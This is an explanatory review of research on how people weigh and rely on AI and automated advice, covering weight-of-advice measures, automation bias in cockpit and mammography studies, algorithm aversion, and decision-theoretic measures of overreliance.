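# How AI recommendations change people's reasoning, engagement and reliance

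## Taking advice from a machine: the basic situation and terms

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision. People use it in medicine, hiring and forecasting, and, since chatbots arrived, in almost any task they can put into words. Research on it comes from psychology, engineering and computer science, and much of it is decades older than today's language models.

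Suppose a radiologist looks at a chest scan and takes a shadow on the lung for a harmless scar. Software then marks the same shadow as probably malignant. She looks again, changes her mind and orders a biopsy. Her initial answer was "harmless", the recommendation was "probably malignant", and her final answer was "suspicious enough for a biopsy". Most research on AI advice compares these three. The initial answer is the visible part of her own judgement, which also includes the confidence and the standard of evidence she would bring to the scan without a recommendation.

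### The judge-advisor arrangement

Psychologists worked with this sequence when the advisors were still mostly human. In the judge-advisor system, a design that researchers usually trace to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley, one participant (the judge) answers a question, receives an answer from an advisor, and may then revise. The advisor has no vote. When the answers are numbers, a simple fraction captures how far the judge moved:

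weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (recommendation − initial answer)

A weight of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the judge adopted it outright.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used the measure in an experiment with 202 participants, who guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound off the true weight. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people in an earlier experiment. The average weight of advice was 0.45 in the algorithm group and 0.30 in the other group. If a participant first guessed 143 pounds, 20 pounds below the advice, a weight of 0.45 would mean moving 9 pounds (9 ÷ 20 = 0.45) to 152, and a weight of 0.30 would mean moving 6 pounds to 149.

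The fraction is undefined when the recommendation equals the initial answer, because the denominator is then zero. It can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 if a judge moves away from the advice or overshoots it, though *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites an estimate that this happens in perhaps fewer than 5% of cases. A group average is ambiguous. An average of 0.45 could mean that everyone moved a little under halfway towards the advice, or that 45% of people copied it and the rest ignored it. Logg and colleagues' participants differed widely, with a standard deviation of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

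If the advisor is one person, about as well informed as the judge, and the two reached their answers independently, the usual benchmark is a weight of 0.5, which averages the two answers. Averaging works because independent errors partly cancel. For example, if one guess is 20 pounds too low and the other is 10 too high, their midpoint is only 5 too low. People generally give advice less weight than this. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Judges moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the advisor suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, and one explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own answer but not those behind the advisor's.

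The descriptions in those experiments concerned perceived quality. If a judge gives half weight to an advisor with an impressive title, the fraction is the same whether the advisor's answer is right or wrong. The fraction measures how far the judge moved toward the advice, and whether moving was wise has to be calculated separately.

On a yes-or-no question such as the radiologist's, a judge who disagrees with the recommendation can only switch or stay, so the fraction is of little use. Researchers usually count switches instead.

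### Trust and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean either what people think of an advisor or what they do with the advice. Lee and See separate the two in their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent (human or machine) will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour. In advice-taking, it means adopting a recommendation that differs from one's own initial answer, as the radiologist did. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing people's choices.

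Lee and See describe trust as part of a sequence taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances permit. An operator may trust an automated controller and intend to use it, but not rely on it because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. By the same reasoning, people can rely on a system without trusting it much, since Lee and See count workload and self-confidence among the other influences on behaviour. A radiologist with sixty scans left in her shift may accept a mark that she half doubts because checking it would take ten minutes. A questionnaire would then correctly record low trust, while the hospital's log would correctly record high reliance.

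Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and a system's actual capability calibration. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust falls short of it. They use the term resolution for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who trusts a system that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution, whatever their average level of trust. Even well-calibrated trust in a system doesn't settle whether a particular recommendation deserves to be followed. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, argue that research on decision support has mostly explained how trust forms and how it affects reliance, and has paid much less attention to this question.

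### Ironies, misuse and disuse

Engineers met these difficulties in control rooms and cockpits. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where automatic systems ran normal operation and a human operator stood by for trouble. Bainbridge observed that designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to replace the operator with automation, but still leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate.

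Those leftover tasks are hard, and the automation makes them harder. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but this skill fades without use. A formerly skilled operator who has spent a long time only watching may set the process swinging back and forth. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong, which demands more skill than usual. They need to know the plant's current state as well. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but someone who must act at once doesn't have that time. Human-factors researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for this loss of practice and awareness, which leaves a person who no longer controls a process unable to step in effectively when the automation fails.

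Watching is no easier, and Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. A deeper difficulty is that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not good enough, the person monitoring it has no adequate standard for checking them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The radiologist is in a similar position if her hospital bought the software because it finds tumours that radiologists miss. Bainbridge also wrote briefly about computers that give advice. She expected operators who follow instructions to react more slowly than those who work out the sequence themselves, and to get no practice in thinking.

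In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined terms for the ways people's use of automation can go wrong. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. Later work on misuse examined automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion and neglect contrary information. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

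Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms. Suppose a fault occurs in 1 case out of 1,000, and an alarm catches practically every fault but also sounds in 5% of healthy cases. In 1,000 cases it will sound about 51 times, and about 50 of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly to experience, but will probably ignore the real one as well. Parasuraman and Riley assign some of the responsibility to designers and managers. They use "abuse" to describe how these people automate a function without due regard for its effect on human performance, and they hold that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

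### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two well-known papers appear to disagree about how people respond to a machine's advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported in *Algorithm Aversion* that people avoid algorithms even when the algorithms are better. Logg and colleagues reported in 2019 that people prefer algorithms.

In the first of Dietvorst and colleagues' five studies, 361 participants played the role of admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done relative to their classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. First, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts beside the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus on ten further forecasts would depend on their own estimates or the model's. Participants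 who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often, even though it was more accurate than they were. Among participants who had done both, the model's forecasts were off by about 23 percentile points on average, and their own were off by about 27.

Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both records saw the model do better. Even these people bet on the model less often than participants who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison. Confidence ratings help explain this. Seeing the model err lowered confidence in the model in all four of those studies, while seeing a human err lowered confidence in the human in only one, although the human errors were larger. Participants who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in both forecasters but still mostly bet on the human,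 so their reliance did not match their stated trust.

Logg and colleagues instead varied only the label on identical advice, and gave participants no record of anyone's performance. As in the photograph task, people gave more weight to the "algorithm" when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, on average they predicted aversion.

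The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues measured how reliance changes after people see an algorithm make mistakes, while Logg and colleagues measured reliance before people had seen any. The same person can favour an algorithm at first and abandon it after seeing it make a few mistakes. Logg and colleagues make this argument, and they tested part of it by reusing one of the 2015 forecasting tasks without any performance record. In that version, 66% of participants chose the algorithm's estimate over their own, and 88% chose it over another participant's.

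The gap between 66% and 88% suggests that some apparent aversion to machines is attachment to one's own opinion. That attachment can't explain all of it, since Dietvorst and colleagues found the same drop after errors when the human alternative was a stranger. The pattern also didn't hold for 70 national security professionals tested by Logg and colleagues. They heavily discounted all advice, whatever its source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people with the same algorithmic advice.

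Appreciation in this sense means preferring an algorithm's advice to a person's, so it is easy to mistake for overreliance. The 2019 paper's results suggest that people rely too little on algorithms, although Vardi and Sedoc cite it as an example of overreliance. In a further experiment with 671 people, participants learned that the human advice came from one person and the algorithm's from the estimates of 314. The best policy was to move about halfway towards the person's advice and all the way to the algorithm's. Participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the person's (0.34 against 0.24), but they underused it by a wider margin.

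Later reviews have examined when people react one way or the other. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for treatment tailored to the individual. Otherwise they favoured humans by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as a typical case where people prefer AI, and therapy and job interviews as cases where they prefer humans. The preference for AI was also stronger in what people said than in what they did, which is another reason to treat attitudes and behaviour separately. A second meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), found a small average aversion among consumers, 0.21 standard deviations, but describes resistance to AI as strongly dependent on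 context and changing fast. An average attitude to AI advice is therefore unlikely to predict much about a given workplace.

### Scoring the final answer

All these experiments control conditions that vary in much everyday use of AI. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) notes that the advice in this literature is typically a fixed number or a short recommendation set by the experimenter. The judge-advisor design also makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Someone who opens a chatbot before thinking about a problem leaves no record of an initial answer, and may never have formed one.

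A final-output evaluation scores only the finished answer of a person working with an AI, so it measures just one of the three quantities. Suppose the radiologist's biopsy finds cancer and the hospital records a correct diagnosis. Over the next year she reads several thousand more scans with the same software, and her reports remain as accurate as before. A score of those reports could miss a change in her own judgement, including what she would see, how sure she would be and how much evidence she would ask for if the software were switched off.

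## Automation bias: following a wrong suggestion, missing what was not flagged

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information. It can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. For example, if a radiologist's software marks a harmless scar as probably malignant, she may order a biopsy that the patient doesn't need. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. If the software leaves a tumour unmarked, the radiologist may pass over a shadow she would have noticed on a scan she read alone. The lack of a mark is also a suggestion, because an unmarked scan looks like an all-clear.

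Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, used the term for errors that result from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", as when a pilot reads the alert instead of the instruments. Later writers mostly use the term for the tendency to rely on automated cues in this way.

Complacency, a related idea from research on monitoring, means checking an automatic process too seldom. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, observe that researchers had usually treated it separately from automation bias. They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. For example, an operator who is busy steering may go ten minutes without glancing at an automated fuel system. That is complacency even if the system works perfectly throughout,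 whereas automation bias appears in what a person decides or fails to notice. The two overlap in omission errors, because someone who isn't monitoring will miss whatever the system misses.

To demonstrate automation bias, an experimenter has to show that the person had better evidence available and didn't use it. Following a wrong suggestion isn't enough, because a doctor who follows software that is right 95 times in 100 will make some mistakes by doing so and may still do better than she would alone.

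### Simulated cockpits

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that met this condition. Eighty students used a simplified flight simulator, where they kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges for readings in the red zone, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate. Of the 100 events in the eight flights, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

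Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct reading was on their screen. Almost a quarter of them followed all six.

Even so, the aided students did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, against 84 for the unaided students. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. Someone who compared only the totals would have recommended the aid without noticing those losses.

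The students who used the aid estimated that it caught about 81% of events. It actually caught 94%, so their reliance can't have come from overestimating its accuracy. The aid didn't free up their attention either, since they tracked the target no better than the unaided students and found the task just as hard. Those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

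Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Mosier and Skitka's group gave them displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400 and reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the alerting system displayed a false fire warning during the flight, virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

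This part of the experiment had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the behaviour came from automation. Aviation Today mentions a study by other researchers that did have one, in which 75% of crews with auto-sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists. Mosier and colleagues also tried making pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Regardless of this treatment, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

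### Wrong suggestions in medicine

Radiologists grade mammograms by how suspicious the image looks, using a standard scale called BI-RADS. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves, making the first 10 all correct to establish the system's credibility and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

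| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the 11 inexperienced readers had been interpreting mammograms for an average of five months. Yet when the AI's suggestions were right, they scored within three points of the most experienced group. Their own skill is unlikely to have been that close. They probably owed much of their score to the suggestions, so the difference in skill showed only when the suggestions were wrong.

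*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that every mammogram came with a suggestion and describes no arm in which the radiologists worked without one. The differences in the table therefore combine the benefit of correct suggestions with the damage from wrong ones. If the inexperienced readers would have graded 50% of the images correctly on their own, correct suggestions raised their score by about 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30. If they would have graded 75% correctly, nearly all of the 60-point difference was damage. Their score of 19.8% with wrong suggestions is low enough that those suggestions very probably did some harm, but the 60-point difference doesn't measure how much. Sánchez adds that a system in clinical use would be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that the readings had no real consequences.

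Some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to an advisor, human or machine, when the answer is uncertain. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, credited either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

Language models offer a different kind of advice, a diagnosis in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional reference sources and choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half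 the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Physicians in the trial earned points for three plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported and opposed each one, their top choice and sensible next steps, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025). Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference reported in the preprint was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top-choice diagnosis alone, the averages were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

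These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors lowered scores only on those three, the physicians lost about 28 points on each, even though consulting the model was voluntary. But both groups had AI advice, so the trial, like the mammography experiment, compares bad help with good help. Some of the 14-point difference may therefore reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than harm from the errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* has since tested a remedy in a trial of 72 AI-trained physicians.

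### Cancers that the software missed

Omission errors have been studied less in medicine. The best direct evidence that Sánchez found is an eye-tracking experiment with ten readers from the breast-screening programme of Britain's National Health Service. They read the same 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of images with many AI errors.

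In their review of omission errors with alerting systems, Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warned that calling these errors "over-reliance" can mislead people about their causes. They described various mechanisms and argued that the usual responses, training and new procedures, don't address all of them. For example, a prompt in one corner of an image might draw a reader's eyes away from a tumour in another, whatever she thinks of the software, so telling her to trust it less would not help much.

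The harm omission errors do in practice depends on how often the software fails and how much it helps the rest of the time. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. Sánchez reports that AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. If radiologists had been missing many more cancers because the software did not flag them, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds. The rate of cancers found between rounds was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI support, so there is no sign of net harm, but the trial can't exclude a small increase.

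The laboratory result and the trial result can both be right. As with Skitka's students, radiologists may overlook some cancers because the software missed them, but find a larger number because it flagged them. The trial's totals don't show whether the radiologists missed tumours they would have caught alone, or whether unaided skill fades after months of such help, as Budzyń and colleagues suspected from a study of colonoscopy.

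### Studies that found less harm

Doctors in a simulated intensive care ward rejected most of the unsafe recommendations they received. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care physicians each examined six patients, each a mannequin with the records of a patient with sepsis. The physicians chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw a recommendation, and chose again. They also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, four safe and two unsafe for each physician.

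The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses, or 92% if requests for a senior colleague's opinion also count as catches. But they would also have stopped 29% of the safe doses. After some of the unsafe recommendations, a researcher playing the bedside nurse followed a script to try to change the physician's mind, and succeeded only 5% of the time.

The unsafe doses were extreme by design, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could exaggerate how often physicians would stop a dangerous recommendation. Physicians might let a moderately wrong dose through. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe doses, but the same weight produces a bigger change when the recommendation is further from the physician's first choice. If that choice is 100 ml an hour and the weight is 0.2, a recommendation of 150 moves the dose by 10, while a recommendation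 of 600 moves it by 100. Some physicians may therefore have refused the unsafe dose but still moved their own dose towards it. Eye-tracking showed that physicians looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not go back to the monitor or the patient's chart any more often.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) supplies the missing comparison with unaided doctors. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant followed every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some of them, so the researchers could count how often a doctor reached the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant without seeing its suggestions.

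In consultations where the assistant's suggestion was wrong, the doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time when they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time when they couldn't. Attributing every accepted wrong recommendation to the AI would therefore overstate its effect, because the doctors would probably have made about two thirds of those mistakes anyway. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a slight protective effect to a fivefold increase in the odds of repeating the assistant's error, so the result is inconclusive and is not evidence of safety. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included a correct one from 62.3% to 74.6%. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

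Other favourable results come from studies in which the advice was good. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American physicians answered four questions about a patient with chest pain, saw or requested advice from GPT-4, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians whose patient was a white man, and from 63% to 80% among those whose patient was a Black woman. The study measured how readily physicians change their minds, but it could not test how well they resist bad advice because the researchers planted no errors.

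On the first question in Goh and colleagues' study, only 12% of the physicians initially chose the correct answer, which was to send the patient to the emergency department, while 62% chose a stress test within two to three days. GPT-4's advice led many of them to correct their answer. When the researchers repeated the prompt on May 2024 versions of ChatGPT, the model sometimes recommended the stress test, which would have confirmed the wrong answer most physicians had started with.

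### What expertise and AI training protect against

Experienced mammogram readers were less affected by wrong suggestions, but even the very experienced ones graded fewer than half the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. In the intensive-care study, experience made little difference. Senior physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and junior physicians stopped 79%. The juniors asked for a second opinion much more often (70% against 28%), and with those requests included, the figures were 91% for seniors and 94% for juniors.

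*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Participants looked at X-rays of arms and hands, gave an answer, and could change it after seeing the AI's output. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong or when students looked at images with an abnormality. Qualified radiographers did benefit on those images, so experience may have helped them use the feedback, but they did not benefit when the AI was wrong.

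Experts can compare a recommendation with their own answer and recognise when it is absurd, which probably explains why intensive-care physicians of all ranks rejected extreme doses. But expertise doesn't ensure that people check the recommendation. The pilots knew that a fire warning needs confirmation, yet they shut down the engine without it. Mosier and colleagues found more omission errors among the more experienced pilots.

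The evidence on AI training is more limited. Every physician in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken the 20-hour course, as Sánchez points out. The trial therefore shows that the course did not prevent automation bias, but it can't show whether the course reduced it.

Skitka's second cockpit experiment compared three kinds of training among 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. Their aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The first group learned that they could check the aid against the instruments, and the second learned that they had to. The third group also learned about commission and omission errors and how to prevent them. It followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the first group and 3.31 in the second. Neither showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction nor adding a second crew member made a significant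 difference.

Nothing the researchers tried reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A plausible reason is that a missing alert, unlike a wrong instruction, gives a trained person no cue to check. The only protection is to keep watching the instruments as if the aid were not there.

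## Overreliance: how much reliance is too much

Experimenters often measure overreliance by counting how many wrong recommendations people accept. The opposite error, under-reliance, is rejecting a correct one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a common definition of overreliance that also includes handing a task to a system when that is undesirable, but accepted errors are easier to count.

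Counting how often people accept wrong recommendations worked well as a measure of overreliance in Skitka's cockpit experiments, because participants could have caught every wrong instruction by checking the instruments. Most people who take advice have nothing so reliable to check it against, so they may have been right to rely on the adviser even when they accept a wrong recommendation.

The count also includes mistakes that people would have made anyway, like those of the Spanish family doctors who reached the AI assistant's wrong diagnosis without seeing it. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that experimenters need to know how people decide without the AI before they can distinguish reliance from decisions people would have made regardless.

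Researchers measure appropriate reliance on AI in different ways. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured it. Ten looked only at whether people's final answers followed correct advice and departed from wrong advice. Another ten also considered people's initial answers.

### Switching when it helps and when it hurts

Those measures come from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They use a sequential design, like the judge-advisor experiments, and leave out every case where the initial answer and the recommendation agree. Two fractions describe the rest:

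relative AI reliance = switches to the correct recommendation ÷ cases with a wrong initial answer and a correct recommendation

relative self-reliance = correct initial answers kept ÷ cases with a correct initial answer and a wrong recommendation

For example, the radiologist might be wrong and the software right on 20 scans. If she switches to the software's answer on 12 of them, her relative AI reliance is 60%. On another 10 scans, she might be right and the software wrong. If she keeps her answer on 7 of those, her relative self-reliance is 70%.

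Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are each easy to maximise alone. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never switches scores the reverse. Someone who switches on a random 30% of disagreements averages 30% and 70%. The two numbers add up to about 100% for anyone who switches without regard to who is right, so only a sum above 100% indicates an ability to tell good advice from bad.

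Schemmer and colleagues measured both in an online experiment with 200 participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In the group that saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. This means participants switched to the AI's verdict in 29.6% of the cases where switching would help and in 28.1% of the cases where it would hurt. They therefore showed almost no sign of telling good advice from bad, although Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Participants' accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it.

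Schemmer and colleagues also saw severe under-reliance, because participants whose initial answer was wrong rejected correct advice about 70% of the time. That interpretation depends on how they chose the reviews. Their AI was normally right 86% of the time, but they picked reviews on which it was right exactly half the time, which is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question. Participants who ignored the AI completely would have lost no accuracy on average, but their relative AI reliance would have been zero.

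A single combined score can be misleading too. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the AI's advice raised a measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one format and 3.8 with another. But participants had become somewhat more willing to follow the AI without getting better at noticing its errors. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without.

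### Why sensible people accept some errors

Suppose the radiologist is right on 80% of scans and the software on 95%, that their errors are independent, and that she can't tell from a scan when the software is wrong. If she follows it on all 1,000 scans, she corrects 190 of her mistakes and replaces 40 right answers with wrong ones, so her accuracy rises from 80% to 95%. By the usual count, though, she has accepted all 50 of the software's errors, and her relative self-reliance is zero. She could improve both measures of reliance by rejecting some of the advice she disagrees with, but about five in six of those rejections would be mistakes.

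Schemmer and colleagues accept this point for what they call random errors, which follow no pattern that a person could detect. If all of an AI's errors are random, people should always follow it if it is more accurate than they are, and never if it is less accurate. Judging case by case helps only if some errors are systematic. For instance, if the software often misreads scans of patients with pacemakers, the radiologist can learn to overrule it on those scans.

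Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish grading reliance by its outcome (whether the accepted advice was right) from grading the strategy behind it. They imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who classify images into 1,000 categories and can always tell when the AI is right. Both follow it in exactly those cases, so their reliance is close to perfect when graded by outcome. But Avery can expect to classify 82% of the images correctly and Blake only 55%. The difference must come from what they do after rejecting a wrong answer, which grading by outcome doesn't measure.

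How much reliance is too much also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that overreliance is the more serious failure in patient care, because acting on a wrong answer can mean giving the wrong dose, while caution is usually safe. This is plausible when the advice is to do something risky, but when the advice is a warning, rejecting it can be more dangerous than following it. If a missed cancer is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, a radiologist should order a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. She would then be right to act on many AI warnings that are probably wrong.

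### The best score available

Researchers need a standard for how much reliance is right before they can say that someone relies too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) derive one from statistical decision theory in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They treat the final decision as a choice between the person's initial answer and the AI's recommendation, and compare the person's choices with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

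To illustrate the framework, suppose a human and an AI judge the same 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. In half of the cases, the human is right 90% of the time and the AI 70%. In the other half, the human is right 50% of the time and the AI 90%.

The **reliance level** is the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this the switch fraction. The person and the AI disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens in 34% of the cases where the person is stronger (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) and 50% of the cases where the AI is stronger (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9). With 500 cases of each kind, there are 170 + 250 = 420 disagreements.

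The **rational baseline** is the best average score achievable by always using the same source. The human alone averages 0.70 and the AI alone averages 0.80, so the baseline is 0.80.

The **rational benchmark** is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the human's answer and the AI's answer, and knows how accurate the human and the AI each are on cases of that kind. They keep the human's answer in the first half of the cases and follow the AI in the second half. They are right 90% of the time in both halves, so the benchmark is 0.90.

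The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 250 of the 420 disagreements, a reliance level of about 0.60. Guo and colleagues define overreliance as a reliance level above the ideal and underreliance as one below it.

Another person follows the AI in a random 60% of disagreements. In 540 cases both sources are right, so this person is right too. Among the disagreements, the AI is right in 260 cases and the human in 160, so this person gets 156 (0.6 × 260) and 64 (0.4 × 160) of them right. The total is 760 out of 1,000, or 0.76. This person relies on the AI exactly as much as the ideal decision-maker does, yet scores lower than the AI alone.

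Guo and colleagues explain such results by splitting the shortfall from the benchmark into two parts. They first calculate the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as the person did, but does so in the disagreements where the AI has the greatest advantage. **Reliance loss** is the gap between the benchmark and that score, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. **Discrimination loss** is the gap between that score and the person's actual score, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

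| Decision-maker | Reliance level | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy | Reliance loss (points) | Discrimination loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 20 | 0 |
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| Follows it in a random 60% of disagreements | 60% | 60% | 40% | 76% | 0 | 14 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 60% | 87% | 84% | 90% | 0 | 0 |

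The table gives both losses in percentage points of accuracy. Guo and colleagues divide them by the distance between the baseline and the benchmark, which is 10 points here, so the random follower has a discrimination loss of 1.4. This person loses more accuracy by following the AI in the wrong cases than a perfect combination of human and AI could gain over the baseline.

Someone who always follows the AI overrelies by Guo and colleagues' definition, but still does better than someone who follows it at random. Always following the AI is the best policy for a person who can't tell the two kinds of case apart. A person with a reliance level of 60% would have to recognise the kind of case in about 29% of disagreements to match the AI's score, and could choose at random in the rest.

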